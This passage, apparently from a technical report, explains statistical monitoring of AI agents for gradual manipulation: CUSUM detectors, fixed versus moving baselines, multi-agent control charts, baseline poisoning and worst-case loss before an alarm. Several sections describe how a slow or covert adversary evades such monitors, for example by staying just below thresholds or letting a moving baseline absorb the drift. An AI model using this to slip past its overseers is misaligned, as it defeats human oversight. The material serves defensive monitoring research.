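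SafeDream's AUC was between 0.908 and 0.915 on three sets of conversations, and its alarm came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model gave a harmful answer. When Yan and colleagues removed the CUSUM, the false-alarm rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%, but the share of attacks caught also rose, from 88.7% to 93.8%, and the warning came 1.49 turns ahead instead of 1.11. Lowering the alarm limit could have had much the same effect, so only a comparison at equal false-alarm rates would show what the CUSUM contributed.

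The hidden states at each turn reflect the whole conversation up to that point, so a suspicious second turn can raise the score again at the third and fourth. Because the CUSUM then counts the same evidence several times, the overseer has to set the CUSUM's limit by testing on real conversations.

A score can also measure how surprising an agent's step is. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a small network on healthy runs to predict measurements of an agent's next step, such as the embedding of its output and the type of action. The score is the prediction error, which goes into a CUSUM. In 1,002 runs with planted failures, Dubey compared this monitor with a simpler one that evaluates each step alone.

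| Steps between the start of the failure and the end of the run | Gain in detection rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 |
| 4 to 8 | 14 |
| 9 or more | 40 |

The theory of accumulation predicts this pattern, although the monitors also differ in how they calculate the score. The monitor that scores surprise caught 66% to 86% of goal drift in four of the five sets of runs that contained it, but at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. An agent that works normally from the wrong document does nothing surprising, and much the same is true of the supplier assistant. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on another, its AUC fell to 0.527 and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the second model raised its AUC to 0.885.

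### Predicting an unsafe state

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor assigns the agent to one of five levels, from safe to violated, instead of adding scores. It bases the level on its running record of data and tools and on whether the latest action can be undone. Reading sensitive data puts an agent at the "mild" level, also using the network raises it to "critical", and sending something irreversibly after that counts as a violation.

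From the training runs, they estimated the chance of moving between levels at each step. An agent at the mild level had a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to "elevated" and a 74% chance of staying where it was. From elevated, the chance of a violation was 7% per step. The chance of a violation within two steps of the mild level is therefore

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24,

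and within five steps it is about 46%. The monitor uses separate estimates for each type of task, because the five-step figure was 85% for communication tasks and below 5% for technical ones. It raises an alarm when the predicted chance is too high, which gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also calculate that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. They get this result because their model has no level for an agent that has finished its task. They acknowledge that the risk within a task's normal length is what matters in practice.

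For an agent that works for months, the bigger difficulty is that the records of which data and tools it has used only grow. Within a few weeks, most office assistants will have read something sensitive and used the network, and the monitor can then barely tell them apart. Resetting the records after each task solves this but discards the history that would reveal slow manipulation, so the method is better at catching leaks within a single task than drift across many tasks.

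### Monitors that read the whole trajectory

A monitor that reads a whole trajectory can detect relationships between steps that a sum of separate scores misses. *DriftNet*, by Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), detects whether an agent has obeyed an instruction planted in something the agent read. It turns each step into an embedding and adds four facts about the step, such as whether a message went to someone outside the user's known contacts. A small neural network then processes all the steps together. It labels the trajectory as compromised or not and marks the steps where the attack entered and took effect, so a reviewer knows where to look.

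The gain was largest when there were few harmful steps. In cases where the agent followed the instruction for a step or two and then returned to its task, DriftNet caught 98.6%, compared with 11.1% for a simple model that counted keywords and outside recipients. When the agent acted on the instruction only after several normal steps, DriftNet caught 93.2% and the simple model 17.1%. DriftNet's overall F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.983 out of 1.

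These trajectories were artificial and had only 3 to 11 steps. They also contained an accidental clue. Each was set in an invented world with a user, a company and contacts, and a lookup based on that world predicted whether the trajectory was compromised with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the more common answer. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report this and accept that the clue may have helped DriftNet.

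In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) rebuilt DriftNet's basic design, because its code was not public, and trained it and several other detectors on the same artificial data. None did better than chance on recordings from another benchmark, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. A language model that had trained on neither dataset reached an AUC of 0.930 when asked whether each action served a goal the user had not set.

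They also show that an AUC can be misleading when attacks are rare. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases in the evaluations they reviewed. When only 2% of sessions contained an attack, one of their detectors with an AUC of 0.879 produced about twelve false alerts for every correct one. DriftNet caught 98.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged only 14 of 947 other trajectories (1.5%), but at a more realistic rate of one attack in a thousand sessions, only about 6% of its alerts would be correct.

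The language model's success in that comparison suggests scoring actions against the task the user assigned. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) does this by asking whether the agent is staying within its role, whether it is still pursuing the assigned goal, and whether evidence supports its actions. A language model reads each step in context and fills in a form. Fixed rules turn the form into three deviations, combine them into a score, and add that score to a running total in which older scores count for less over time.

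On trajectories where every step used legitimate tools, the best of nine single-step measures had an AUC of 0.735. Scoring the finished trajectories on role, goal and evidence gave AUCs between 0.974 and 0.989. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second method judged whole trajectories rather than single steps. A single-step AUC of 0.735 is still useful. If steps were independent, a CUSUM of the step scores could detect a lasting change after about a dozen steps.

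The three-question monitor, applied step by step with either of two larger language models, detected drift with an F1 above 0.93 in all three kinds of work tested and left at least 95.8% of harmless trajectories unflagged. Showing a general safety judge more of the trajectory didn't achieve this. He and colleagues also paired trajectories with the wrong tasks, and the deviation scores rose as expected, with AUCs between 0.962 and 0.999. So the monitor was responding to the match between the task and the actions.

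It did much worse when an agent kept taking plausible steps without making real progress, or continued after the work was complete. The median F1 for such cases was 0.18, though it reached 0.98 in one set of desktop tasks, where a changed setting or a saved file shows that the work is finished. Research that consists only of reading documents has no such marker. Comparing cloud suppliers is mostly this kind of research, so an overseer should ask the assistant to record, before it begins, what would settle each comparison.

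Testing a monitor on finished trajectories can overstate how well it works live. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested monitors on models' written reasoning and found that they did worse when they had to decide after each step than when they read the whole text. In the step-by-step test, monitors left between 17.8% and 96.7% of acceptable texts unflagged, depending on the model used. The live monitors had less information and had to make more decisions, so the test doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the worse results.

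### When a single threshold does as well

Elaborate statistics don't always help. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain threshold with two versions of a sequential test, which builds up evidence step by step. All three used the same scores, from models that check mathematical solutions or look for harmful content.

To set the threshold, the overseer runs the monitor on n conversations known to be safe and counts those in which any score would have raised an alarm. To keep the average chance of a false alarm per conversation at or below ε, this count must be no more than ε(n + 1) − 1. With 199 safe conversations and a target of 5%, the limit is nine. Because the count is of whole conversations, it already accounts for the monitor checking each one many times.

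On mathematical solutions, the sequential tests caught more errors than the plain threshold but raised their alarms later. In the two evaluations on harmful content, the plain threshold caught the most cases in one and a sequential test caught the most in the other. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. With about 30% false alarms, monitors that used a model trained to check mathematics caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while those that relied on the answering model's own confidence in its words caught about half.

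This is consistent with the case for accumulation. The checking models read everything written so far before giving each score, so they had already combined the evidence and a second layer of accumulation had less to add. The texts were also self-contained, whereas the supplier assistant's drift runs through months of separate comparisons. For a single conversation, a calibrated threshold on a score based on all of it is a sensible first choice. An overseer needs a running total when the change extends beyond what the scoring model can read at once.

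### Summaries of summaries

A language model can also read across many sessions if they are summarized first. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic does this for AI models that operate a computer. A single request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site, but thousands of such requests could come from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each request separately can't tell the two apart, and averaging the scores doesn't help.

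Anthropic's system first has a model summarise what the user wanted in each interaction and what happened as a result, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) to a few hundred. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes an overall summary that describes any harmful pattern, assigns a level of harm and cites the interactions that support its conclusion. Human reviewers check the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The model also has instructions to report clearly harmful uses that nobody listed in advance, which is how it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

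Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged that 96% were accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm. They also found the overall summaries highly reliable, but Sumers and colleagues don't give a figure for this or estimate how many harmful users the system missed.

A summary adequate for judging one interaction may leave out what matters over months. "The assistant noted an outage at supplier B" is accurate and complete, but it doesn't show that the assistant never saw a page about A's outage. An overseer can reduce this risk by asking for the same fields in every summary, such as the winner, the sources read and the outages recorded for each supplier. A program can then count the outages recorded for A and B and compare them with the suppliers' public status pages. A CUSUM can track A's wins.

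## Choosing the baseline: fixed or moving

All the scores so far measure how far an agent departs from a baseline, so a wrong baseline makes every later calculation wrong. The overseer can set the baseline once, from a period of accepted behaviour, or keep re-estimating it from recent behaviour. A fixed baseline goes out of date as the agent learns, while a moving one adjusts to the changes. But a moving baseline also adjusts to manipulation that is slow enough, as do employee profiles that update themselves.

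### The same limit with two baselines

Suppose that in each of the first four months, supplier A gets 30% of the spending that the assistant recommends. An alarm sounds when A's share exceeds the baseline by more than 8 percentage points. The fixed baseline stays at 30%, and the moving baseline is the average of the previous three months. The table shows two ways the example could continue. In one, A cuts its prices in month 5 and its share jumps to 40%. In the other, someone influences the assistant and A's share rises by 3 points a month.

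| Month | Price cut: A's share | Above fixed | Above moving | Slow influence: A's share | Above fixed | Above moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 10 (alarm) | 10 (alarm) | 33 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 40 | 10 (alarm) | 6.7 | 36 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 40 | 10 (alarm) | 3.3 | 39 | 9 (alarm) | 6 |
| 8 | 40 | 10 (alarm) | 0 | 42 | 12 (alarm) | 6 |
| 9 | 40 | 10 (alarm) | 0 | 45 | 15 (alarm) | 6 |
| 10 | 40 | 10 (alarm) | 0 | 48 | 18 (alarm) | 6 |

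With the fixed baseline, the overseer gets an alarm every month about a price cut everyone already knows about. With the moving baseline, it gets one alarm about the price cut and none about the manipulation, although A's share has risen by more than half.

The gap of 6 points follows from the length of the window. The average of the last w readings lags (w + 1)/2 readings behind the current one, so if readings rise by s each time, the gap settles at

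s(w + 1)/2.

With a three-month window and a limit of 8 points, a steady rise of 4 points a month or less never triggers an alarm. An eleven-month window lowers that figure to 1.3 points a month, but the baseline then takes eleven months to adjust fully to a price cut.

The causes could also be reversed. A's service might have improved a little each month, and one planted note might have caused the jump to 40%. The shares alone don't show which changes were legitimate.

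### Control charts for agents that learn from one another

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tests both baselines on simulated agents. The monitor puts the same questions to every agent at each step. It turns the answers into embeddings, averages repeated answers to the same question, and measures how far apart any two sets of answers are. It then gives each agent a point in a "behaviour space" at each step, so that the distances between points match the distances between sets of answers as closely as possible. An agent that starts answering differently moves away from its earlier points.

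To follow the whole group, the monitor compares the agents' points at one step with their points at another, and repeats the placing with one point for each step. In the experiments these points lay on a line, so the chart plots a single number Sₜ for each step t. The alarm sounds when Sₜ falls outside

μ̂ ± kσ̂,

where μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of S over a reference window and k sets the sensitivity.

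The simulation tested five GPT-4o mini agents on 50 questions. Each agent began with the answers to ten questions in its memory. Forty of the answers were permanent, while the other ten changed from time to time. When an answer changed, only the agent that had started with it learned the new one directly. At each step, every agent picked another at random, asked it five questions, and stored the replies. Agents that never replaced old answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, which is no better than chance. Agents that replaced them were much more accurate, so a useful monitor has to tolerate agents updating their answers.

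The fixed chart used steps 100 to 300 as its reference. Nobody was manipulating the agents, yet the readings drifted below the lower limit and raised repeated alarms. On a chart that used the latest 200 steps as its reference, the readings stayed mostly within the limits.

Next, one of the five agents turned hostile at step 400 and began answering some questions with a planted phrase, eventually using it in 75% of its answers. When it made this change over 10 steps, the moving chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the chart's limits rose along with the readings, so most readings stayed inside them. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply after the fast change and then partly recovered. After the slow change, it declined gradually and settled at a lower level than after the fast one.

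Helm and colleagues then compared changes over 100 and 800 steps with no change, using 100 runs of each and a moving window of 200 steps. The 100-step change produced a clear burst of alarms whether k was 2, 3 or 5. The 800-step change produced fewer alarms at every setting, and with k at 5 its alarm rate was almost the same as with no hostile agent. A threshold of five standard deviations makes the slow change look better hidden than it would be on most charts, because normal readings almost never fall that far from the mean. To save money, they also replaced the language model in these runs with a simple program that passed on the planted phrase 80% of the time, roughly as often as the real model had.

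With the same kind of program, they simulated networks of up to 100,000 agents. In one setting, 100 hostile agents in the largest network got their phrase into the memories of 57% of the others without raising the moving chart's alarm rate. In another, a single hostile agent reached all the others, and in networks of 1,000 agents or more the alarm rate rose to between 1.4 and 1.8 times its usual level. But a reviewer who normally sees five false alarms a month would probably think little of seeing eight.

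### How a shift disappears into the baseline

Helm and colleagues prove a result they call the detection window. Suppose readings are independent and have the same distribution until some moment, after which every reading is shifted by δ. Once w more readings have arrived, the reference window contains only shifted readings. The latest reading and the mean it is compared with have then both moved by δ, so the difference between them has the same distribution as before the shift. From then on, the chance of an alarm is the false-alarm rate.

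The signal fades gradually until then. After j shifted readings, the visible part of the shift is about

δ(1 − j/w).

A moving baseline with a window of 200 events gradually absorbs a shift of half a standard deviation. With a per-event threshold of 3 standard deviations, the chance of an alarm before the shift disappears is a little under one half, compared with about one in four over 200 events with no shift. With a fixed baseline, the alarm is certain to sound eventually, after 161 events on average.

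A CUSUM does better against a sudden shift like this. With the allowance of 0.25 used earlier, its total climbs for the first 100 events and would reach 12.5 without random variation, well above the corrected alarm limit of about 8.0. But it can't add up evidence that the moving baseline has already removed. If the mean score rises by 0.0002 at each event, a 200-event baseline lags the current mean by about 0.02, far less than the allowance. The average time between alarms then falls only from 741 events to about 600 (ignoring errors in estimating the baseline). After 5,000 events the agent has moved by one standard deviation, and a CUSUM with a fixed baseline would raise an alarm about every 11 events.

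A fixed-baseline CUSUM adds up legitimate change as well as manipulation, so it can raise false alarms. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), which studied monitors that compare an agent's predictions with what happens next, reports that CUSUM gave false alarms more than 95% of the time when there was no drift. The prediction errors varied over time even in normal operation. The paper calls CUSUM fundamentally unsuited to such signals. A less sweeping conclusion is that an overseer should remove predictable variation from the scores before adding them up.

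Helm and colleagues also prove that a lasting change can escape a moving-baseline chart, whatever the chart's window and threshold. If the change is below a certain size, a manipulator can spread it out so that the chance of an alarm is arbitrarily close to the false-alarm rate. Lengthening the window doesn't prevent this, but it does force the manipulator to take more time.

The proof assumes that ordinary readings are independent and have a constant distribution, which Helm and colleagues admit isn't true in practice or in their simulation. It also assumes that the effect on the group is roughly proportional to the number of hostile answers and small at each step when such answers are rare, and that there are enough hostile agents for the result to be predictable. Helm and colleagues don't derive these properties from how agents behave, so the theorem gives no estimate of how long a real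 manipulator would need.

### The learning-security tradeoff

From these results, Helm and colleagues state a tradeoff between detecting hostile drift and avoiding extra false alarms when agents learn from real changes in the world. They prove that the moving baseline misses slow hostile drift and that the fixed baseline raises false alarms after a large enough legitimate change.

The proof doesn't cover their further claim that each baseline also achieves the other aim. The moving baseline tolerates only gradual learning. By their detection-window result, a sudden legitimate change raises the alarm rate until the window fills, as A's price cut did in month 5. A fixed baseline detects only manipulation that moves the number on the chart.

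Helm and colleagues also make the wider conjecture that, under suitable conditions, no monitor can achieve both aims against every adversary. This is plausible for a monitor that sees only the agents' behaviour. If better service from A and a set of misleading web pages led to exactly the same recommendations, the monitor could not tell from the recommendations which had happened. An overseer who can look up A's prices and outages has more evidence. Helm and colleagues expect the tradeoff to remain even for monitors that can read an agent's reasoning and memory, but call this an open question. The survey *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) also lists telling legitimate learning from hostile changes to an agent's beliefs as an unsolved problem.

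### Earlier work on poisoned detectors

Computer security researchers ran into this problem long before AI agents had memories. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that learned a large computer network's normal traffic patterns and looked for floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a target. The detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it had flagged. An attacker could add a little extra traffic each week until a flood resembled what the detector had learned to accept.

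When the added traffic raised the average load on the affected links by 5% a week, the share of floods the detector missed rose from 3.67% to 50% in three weeks. At 15% a week, that share exceeded 70%. Leaving out flagged data didn't prevent this, because at growth rates of 5% or less the detector rejected only about a twentieth of the added traffic.

Rubinstein and colleagues used simulated traffic for this test because their six months of real records changed so much from week to week that the detector often worked poorly even without an attacker. They note that a learning detector can't distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. Their proposed replacement detector relied on medians and similar measures, which a few extreme values barely affect. Nelson (2010) reports in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that it roughly halved the attacker's success when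 the poisoning lasted a single week. Such measures help while the poisoned data are a minority, but if most of the recent data have shifted, the median shifts too.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can move a baseline. Their detector takes the average of past data as its centre and accepts any new point within a radius r. Accepted points then become part of the average. If an attacker supplies every new point, the distance D that the centre can move, measured in radii, depends on how much old data the detector keeps. With n points at the start and i added by the attacker,

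D ≤ ln(1 + i/n) if the detector keeps all its data,

D = i/n if it keeps a fixed number of points, n.

The table gives the number of added points needed when n is 1,000.

| Distance moved, in radii | Keeping all data | Keeping 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,000 | 5,000 |

When the baseline keeps all past data, each new point counts for less than the one before, so an attacker needs an extremely large number of points to shift it far. For the same reason, the baseline becomes very slow to follow legitimate change.

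A cap on the attacker's share of the data works better. Suppose a fraction ν of new points comes from the attacker and the rest are honest, with an average that stays at the original centre. At each step the attacker pushes the centre away by ν/n on average, and the honest points pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two are equal when

D = ν/(1 − ν),

and the centre can't be expected to move further, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the data can move it by about 0.05 radii, and one with 20% by 0.25.

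Kloft and Laskov checked this on real web requests and 20 kinds of attack. They calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5% and 20% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack, the calculated share was 15.2%, and a simulated attempt failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. They also recommend watching for false alarms, because a detector starts to reject legitimate data once an attacker has shifted its baseline far enough. If false alarms exceed a set rate, the detector stops updating and returns to a saved safe state.

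The guarantee depends on honest data keeping the same average, so it doesn't resolve the choice between a fixed and a moving baseline for an agent that is supposed to learn. Someone manipulating an AI agent may also influence far more than 20% of its behaviour, since one harmful entry in a shared memory could affect every recommendation.

An overseer can still use the cap when updating a moving baseline. If the log records what the agent read before each recommendation, the overseer can limit recommendations that followed any one publisher's pages to 5% of the baseline data. But a vendor with a dozen publisher names could supply 60% of that data, and the formula then allows a shift of 1.5 radii. So the overseer also needs a cap for each supplier that benefits, like the totals described earlier.

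### Changing the reference by recorded decision

The safest general rule is to keep an approved baseline that changes only when a person decides to change it. The record of that decision should include the old and new baselines, the reason for the change, the approver's name and evidence from outside the agent. The reason should be something a reviewer can check, such as "A cut its list prices by 12% on 3 May", rather than a restatement of the alarm, such as "The assistant now prefers A".

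The new baseline shouldn't come from the behaviour under suspicion. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends measuring normal variation by running an agent many times on the same task, with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory. The overseer of the supplier assistant can do this with a copy that has only the approved memory, first at the old prices and then at the new ones. Suppose the copy gives supplier A 30% of spending at the old prices and 37% at the new ones. If the working assistant gives A 40%, the price cut explains 7 of the 10 extra percentage points, and the overseer need only watch the other 3. Adjusting a doctor's expected number of patient deaths for the patients' ages follows the same idea.

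Approved changes can also add up. Five approved increases of 3 points each raise the baseline by 15 points, as a moving baseline could. As with the accounting errors, the overseer should check the total movement since the first baseline and order a full review when it passes a set limit.

An agent with several normal patterns of work may need several references. *Detect, Repair and Audit*, a 2026 paper on defending energy forecasts, describes a system that keeps a set of clean records for each electricity user and doesn't add to it after the user joins. For each new period, the system picks the closest clean record and recalibrates its thresholds. If even the closest record is too different from the new period, the system doesn't attempt a repair. An overseer could keep separate references for routine purchases and year-end contract renewals, and send anything that matches neither to a person.

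### Running both baselines

A fixed and a moving chart cost little to run side by side, and the combination tells a reviewer more than either alone.

| Fixed baseline | Moving baseline | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | A large and recent change |
| Alarm | No alarm | A slow change, or an old one that the moving baseline has absorbed |
| No alarm | Alarm | A sudden change within the original range, such as the repair of an agent that had drifted |
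| No alarm | No alarm | No change large enough to detect |

Slow manipulation usually belongs in the second row, but so does legitimate learning. Overseers will be tempted to ignore that row because it fills up with changes they already know about. Recording decisions to update the fixed baseline solves much of this problem, since each approved change clears the alarms it explains and leaves the rest.

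*MCPShield* (2026), a monitor for the outside tools that agents use, also compares recent behaviour with a baseline period. A language model scores the difference from 1 to 5 and is instructed that a change such as a new web domain can be harmless. This avoids treating all change as hostile, but the score then depends on the model's judgement of what is harmless. Because a careful manipulator will supply an innocent explanation, the score is better suited to prioritising alarms than to dismissing them.

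### Separating facts that should change from those that shouldn't

The simulation by Helm and colleagues fed the permanent and changing questions into the same chart, and splitting them would have helped. Agents normally answered the 40 permanent questions almost perfectly, so those questions can have a fixed baseline and an answer key. If an agent gets each one wrong 1% of the time, the chance of four or more errors in a round of 40 is below one in 1,000. A hostile agent that corrupted a tenth of those answers would soon stand out, however gradually it did so.

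For the supplier assistant, the permanent questions might cover the company's spending limits, the terms of signed contracts and the right choice in a set of old comparisons with archived prices. Some of these will change eventually, and changing them calls for a recorded decision. Answers to the changing questions, such as today's prices, need to be compared with an outside source instead of the assistant's past answers, because its price for B can be wrong even if it reported the same price last month.

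This leaves matters of judgement, which have no correct answer to check against. Whether A's faster support is worth a higher price, for example, depends on what the company values. A manipulator can change how the assistant weighs the facts without changing any checkable fact. Repeated questions can also measure the assistant's preferences, but they have to be designed differently.

### Protecting the reference period

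A fixed baseline is unreliable if manipulation had already begun during the reference period. Suppose clean scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but a manipulator has raised the second half of a 200-score reference by one standard deviation. The baseline then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12. A limit three standard deviations above the mean rises from 3 to about 3.85, and a CUSUM measures only half the shift.

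*Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a simulation of connected agents in which a badly calibrated drift threshold was 0.126 instead of about 0.052. One agent with a large planted drift received only a mild warning under the inflated threshold, but the most serious flag under the corrected one.

Helm and colleagues point out a similar risk in their own method. They fitted the behaviour space to all the steps at once, including later ones, which a live monitor can't do. It would have to fit the space to a reference period instead, and an adversary active during that period could influence how the monitor measures all later behaviour.

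The overseer can reduce these risks by building the reference from controlled runs on checked documents, before the agent reads anything from outside. The reference should be stored where the agent can't write to it, and it needs to contain enough scores. The mean of 25 scores has a standard error of 0.2, so it could easily come out 0.2 too low. Ordinary scores would then look like a small lasting shift, and the CUSUM used above would give a false alarm about every 120 events instead of every 741. With 400 scores, the standard error is 0.05. Collecting that many from live use would take nine months at ten recommendations a week, but an overseer can produce them from test runs in a day.

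## Limiting the loss before an alarm

No monitor catches every slow change early, and a moving baseline may absorb some changes completely. The overseer can still work out how much a manipulator could gain before an alarm, and whether the company can afford it. For a steady manipulation,

loss before alarm = harm per event × detection delay.

The accumulated shift in the earlier examples is this loss, measured in standard deviations. A shift of half a standard deviation led to a loss of about 80 with the per-event threshold and 14 with a CUSUM. But a manipulator who knows the detector can choose a shift that causes a larger loss.

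### The most a steady manipulator can gain

A larger shift does more harm per event but triggers the alarm sooner, so a shift of intermediate size does the most total harm. The table gives that maximum for constant shifts and a false-alarm interval of 741, with each unit worth $1,000 as before.

| Detector | Worst expected loss, in units | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Per-event threshold of 3 | 87 | 87,000 |
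| CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.5 | 27 | 27,000 |
| CUSUM tuned to the actual shift | 21 | 21,000 |

The last row is a benchmark, because the overseer doesn't know the actual shift. On Lorden's measure of delay, CUSUM is optimal for a known shift, so no other detector with this false-alarm interval can bring the worst case below about 21.

These figures are averages. With the per-event threshold, one manipulation in ten would gain more than about 200 units. The figures also leave out very large single events. A recommendation that misdirects $100,000 may trigger an alarm at once, but by then the company has lost the money. The overseer still needs a limit on single events, such as a rule that a person must approve any contract above $20,000.

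Ramtin and colleagues show that, against an adversary who knows the false-alarm setting, the worst-case loss grows with the square root of the false-alarm interval. Making false alarms ten times rarer would raise that loss from 21 units to about 66. Against a fixed shift of half a deviation, the same change adds only about 18 events of delay, or 9 units of loss. The loss grows more in the first case because the adversary responds to the stricter setting with a smaller shift. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that the delay can then grow in proportion to the false-alarm interval, instead of its logarithm. The proof covers separate events, like those of an agent.

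Bold manipulation can do more harm than slow manipulation. If harm rises with the square of the shift, the CUSUM formulas give a larger total loss before an alarm for large shifts than for small ones. For example, a slightly generous recommendation might do almost no harm, while a terrible one ties the company to the wrong supplier for years. The overseer should estimate how harm grows with the shift before tuning a detector to small shifts.

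### Measuring a detector by the deviation it permits

Engineers who protect water plants and power grids compare detectors in a similar way. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) assume an attacker who knows the detector and always stays just below its threshold. Every detector then has a detection rate of zero, so detection rates can't be used to compare them. Urbina and colleagues instead plot the largest deviation the attacker can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms.

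In an experiment on a room-sized water treatment plant, the attacker made a sensor report that a tank was filling more slowly than it was. The tank would overflow if the true level rose 0.3 metres above the reported level. When the detector checked each reading separately, hidden attacks could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. A CUSUM prevented the spill with about one false alarm every three hours. It also limited hidden attacks better than the single-reading check on data from a large US water utility and in most settings of a simulated power grid.

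Suppose, for example, that a manipulator of the supplier assistant can set every score exactly. With the per-event threshold, the manipulator can keep each score just below 3, which adds up to nearly 300 units over 100 recommendations. With the CUSUM tuned to 0.5, the manipulator can use up the limit of about 8 once and then add only the allowance of 0.25 per event, for a total of about 33 units over 100 recommendations. Neither detector raises an alarm, so the loss keeps growing for as long as the manipulation lasts.

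Few outsiders have such exact control. Urbina and colleagues point out that an attack on a pump is harder to hide than one on a sensor, because the attacker can't fully predict how the plant will respond. Similarly, a vendor who plants web pages doesn't know how the assistant will weigh them. An agent with its own aim is more dangerous in this respect because it chooses the recommendations itself.

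Better predictions also reduce how far an attacker can deviate without raising an alarm. In a test on water acidity, the attacker needed more than five minutes to reach a harmful level undetected when the detector used the best model of the plant, and less than three with the other two models. Similarly, an overseer who predicts A's wins from prices and contract terms would let a manipulator deviate less without detection than one who uses A's average share.

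No detector of this kind works if the attacker controls all of its inputs. According to *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an attacker who knows the system fully and can alter both its sensors and its actuators is provably undetectable. The review also covers a second measure of security, the smallest number of components an attacker must take over. For an assistant, that number is one if the same publisher supplies both the pages that influence it and the price list used to check it.

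### A monitor that stops the agent permanently

Passing a test before deployment doesn't limit later losses either. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) tested a simulated banking agent, which passed all 48 assessments while an attacker stayed inactive. After each assessment, the agent received four more tasks, once with the attacker planting instructions in what it read and once without. It broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks with the attacker active, and in none of the 191 completed tasks without. The XZ attacker likewise behaved well until the account had earned trust.

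Singh's remedy is to keep monitoring after deployment and stop the agent permanently at an alarm. Each task either ends in a violation or doesn't. The overseer sets a reference rate p₀, the highest violation rate to expect from an honest agent, and a number of tasks H. The monitor then works like the imaginary bets described earlier, but with a single dollar. It splits the dollar equally among H different violation rates, all above p₀. After t tasks with K violations, the monitor has multiplied the stake on rate r by

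(r/p₀)^K × ((1 − r)/(1 − p₀))^(t − K).

The agent stops when the combined stakes reach 1/α dollars, which is 20 dollars when α is 0.05. If the agent's violation rate never exceeds p₀, the bets are fair at best, so the chance that one dollar ever grows to 20 is at most one in 20.

Mixing over many rates is what limits the harm. Suppose the agent has committed E more violations than the p₀t that the reference rate allows. One of the stakes is on a rate close to the observed one, and the logarithm of its growth is at least about 2E²/t. If the agent is still running, that figure must be below log(H/α), because otherwise this stake alone would have reached the limit. E is therefore less than about √(½t log(H/α)). Singh's full bound, for deployments of at least eight tasks, is

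E ≤ √(½H(log(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀).

The ε accounts for the gap between the observed rate and the nearest stake, and the 1 accounts for the violation that triggers the alarm. These are the results for a reference rate of 0.225 and an α of 0.05.

| Tasks | Violations at the reference rate | Most excess violations | Excess per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.5 | 22 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 225 | 74 | 0.07 |
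| 10,000 | 2,250 | 257 | 0.03 |

When the number of tasks grows a hundredfold, the bound on excess violations grows only about twelvefold. The bound holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, regardless of what the attacker knows or whether the tasks are independent.

A monitor that bets everything on one rate has no such protection. If it bets on 0.88, its stake tends to shrink whenever the actual rate is below about 0.58. An attacker who stays just under that level gets 0.35 excess violations per task, or about 3,500 in 10,000 tasks. Singh calculates that in 100 tasks the best possible attacker would get 35.2 excess violations against this monitor and 13.7 against the mixture. The comparison favors the mixture, because 0.88 is an extreme rate to bet on and a lower one would allow the attacker fewer excess violations.

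Singh also tested the monitors against a live adversary, a language model that decided before each task whether to plant an instruction in what the banking agent read. The adversary had access to the monitor's rule and current value. The table gives averages over 48 deployments of up to 24 tasks, with a reference rate of 0.05.

| Monitor | Deployments stopped | Tasks run | Violations | Violations per task run |
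|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.00 | 12.00 | 0.50 |
| One rate (0.5) | 38 | 16.69 | 4.71 | 0.28 |
| Mixture | 45 | 12.21 | 3.81 | 0.31 |

The mixture cut violations by 68%, but the agent also ran only half as many tasks. At the unmonitored rate, those 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations. Roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided therefore came from running fewer tasks, and the other 2.3 from the adversary committing fewer violations per task. The mixture also had fewer violations than the single-rate monitor because it stopped the agent sooner, since the violation rate per task was slightly higher under the mixture.

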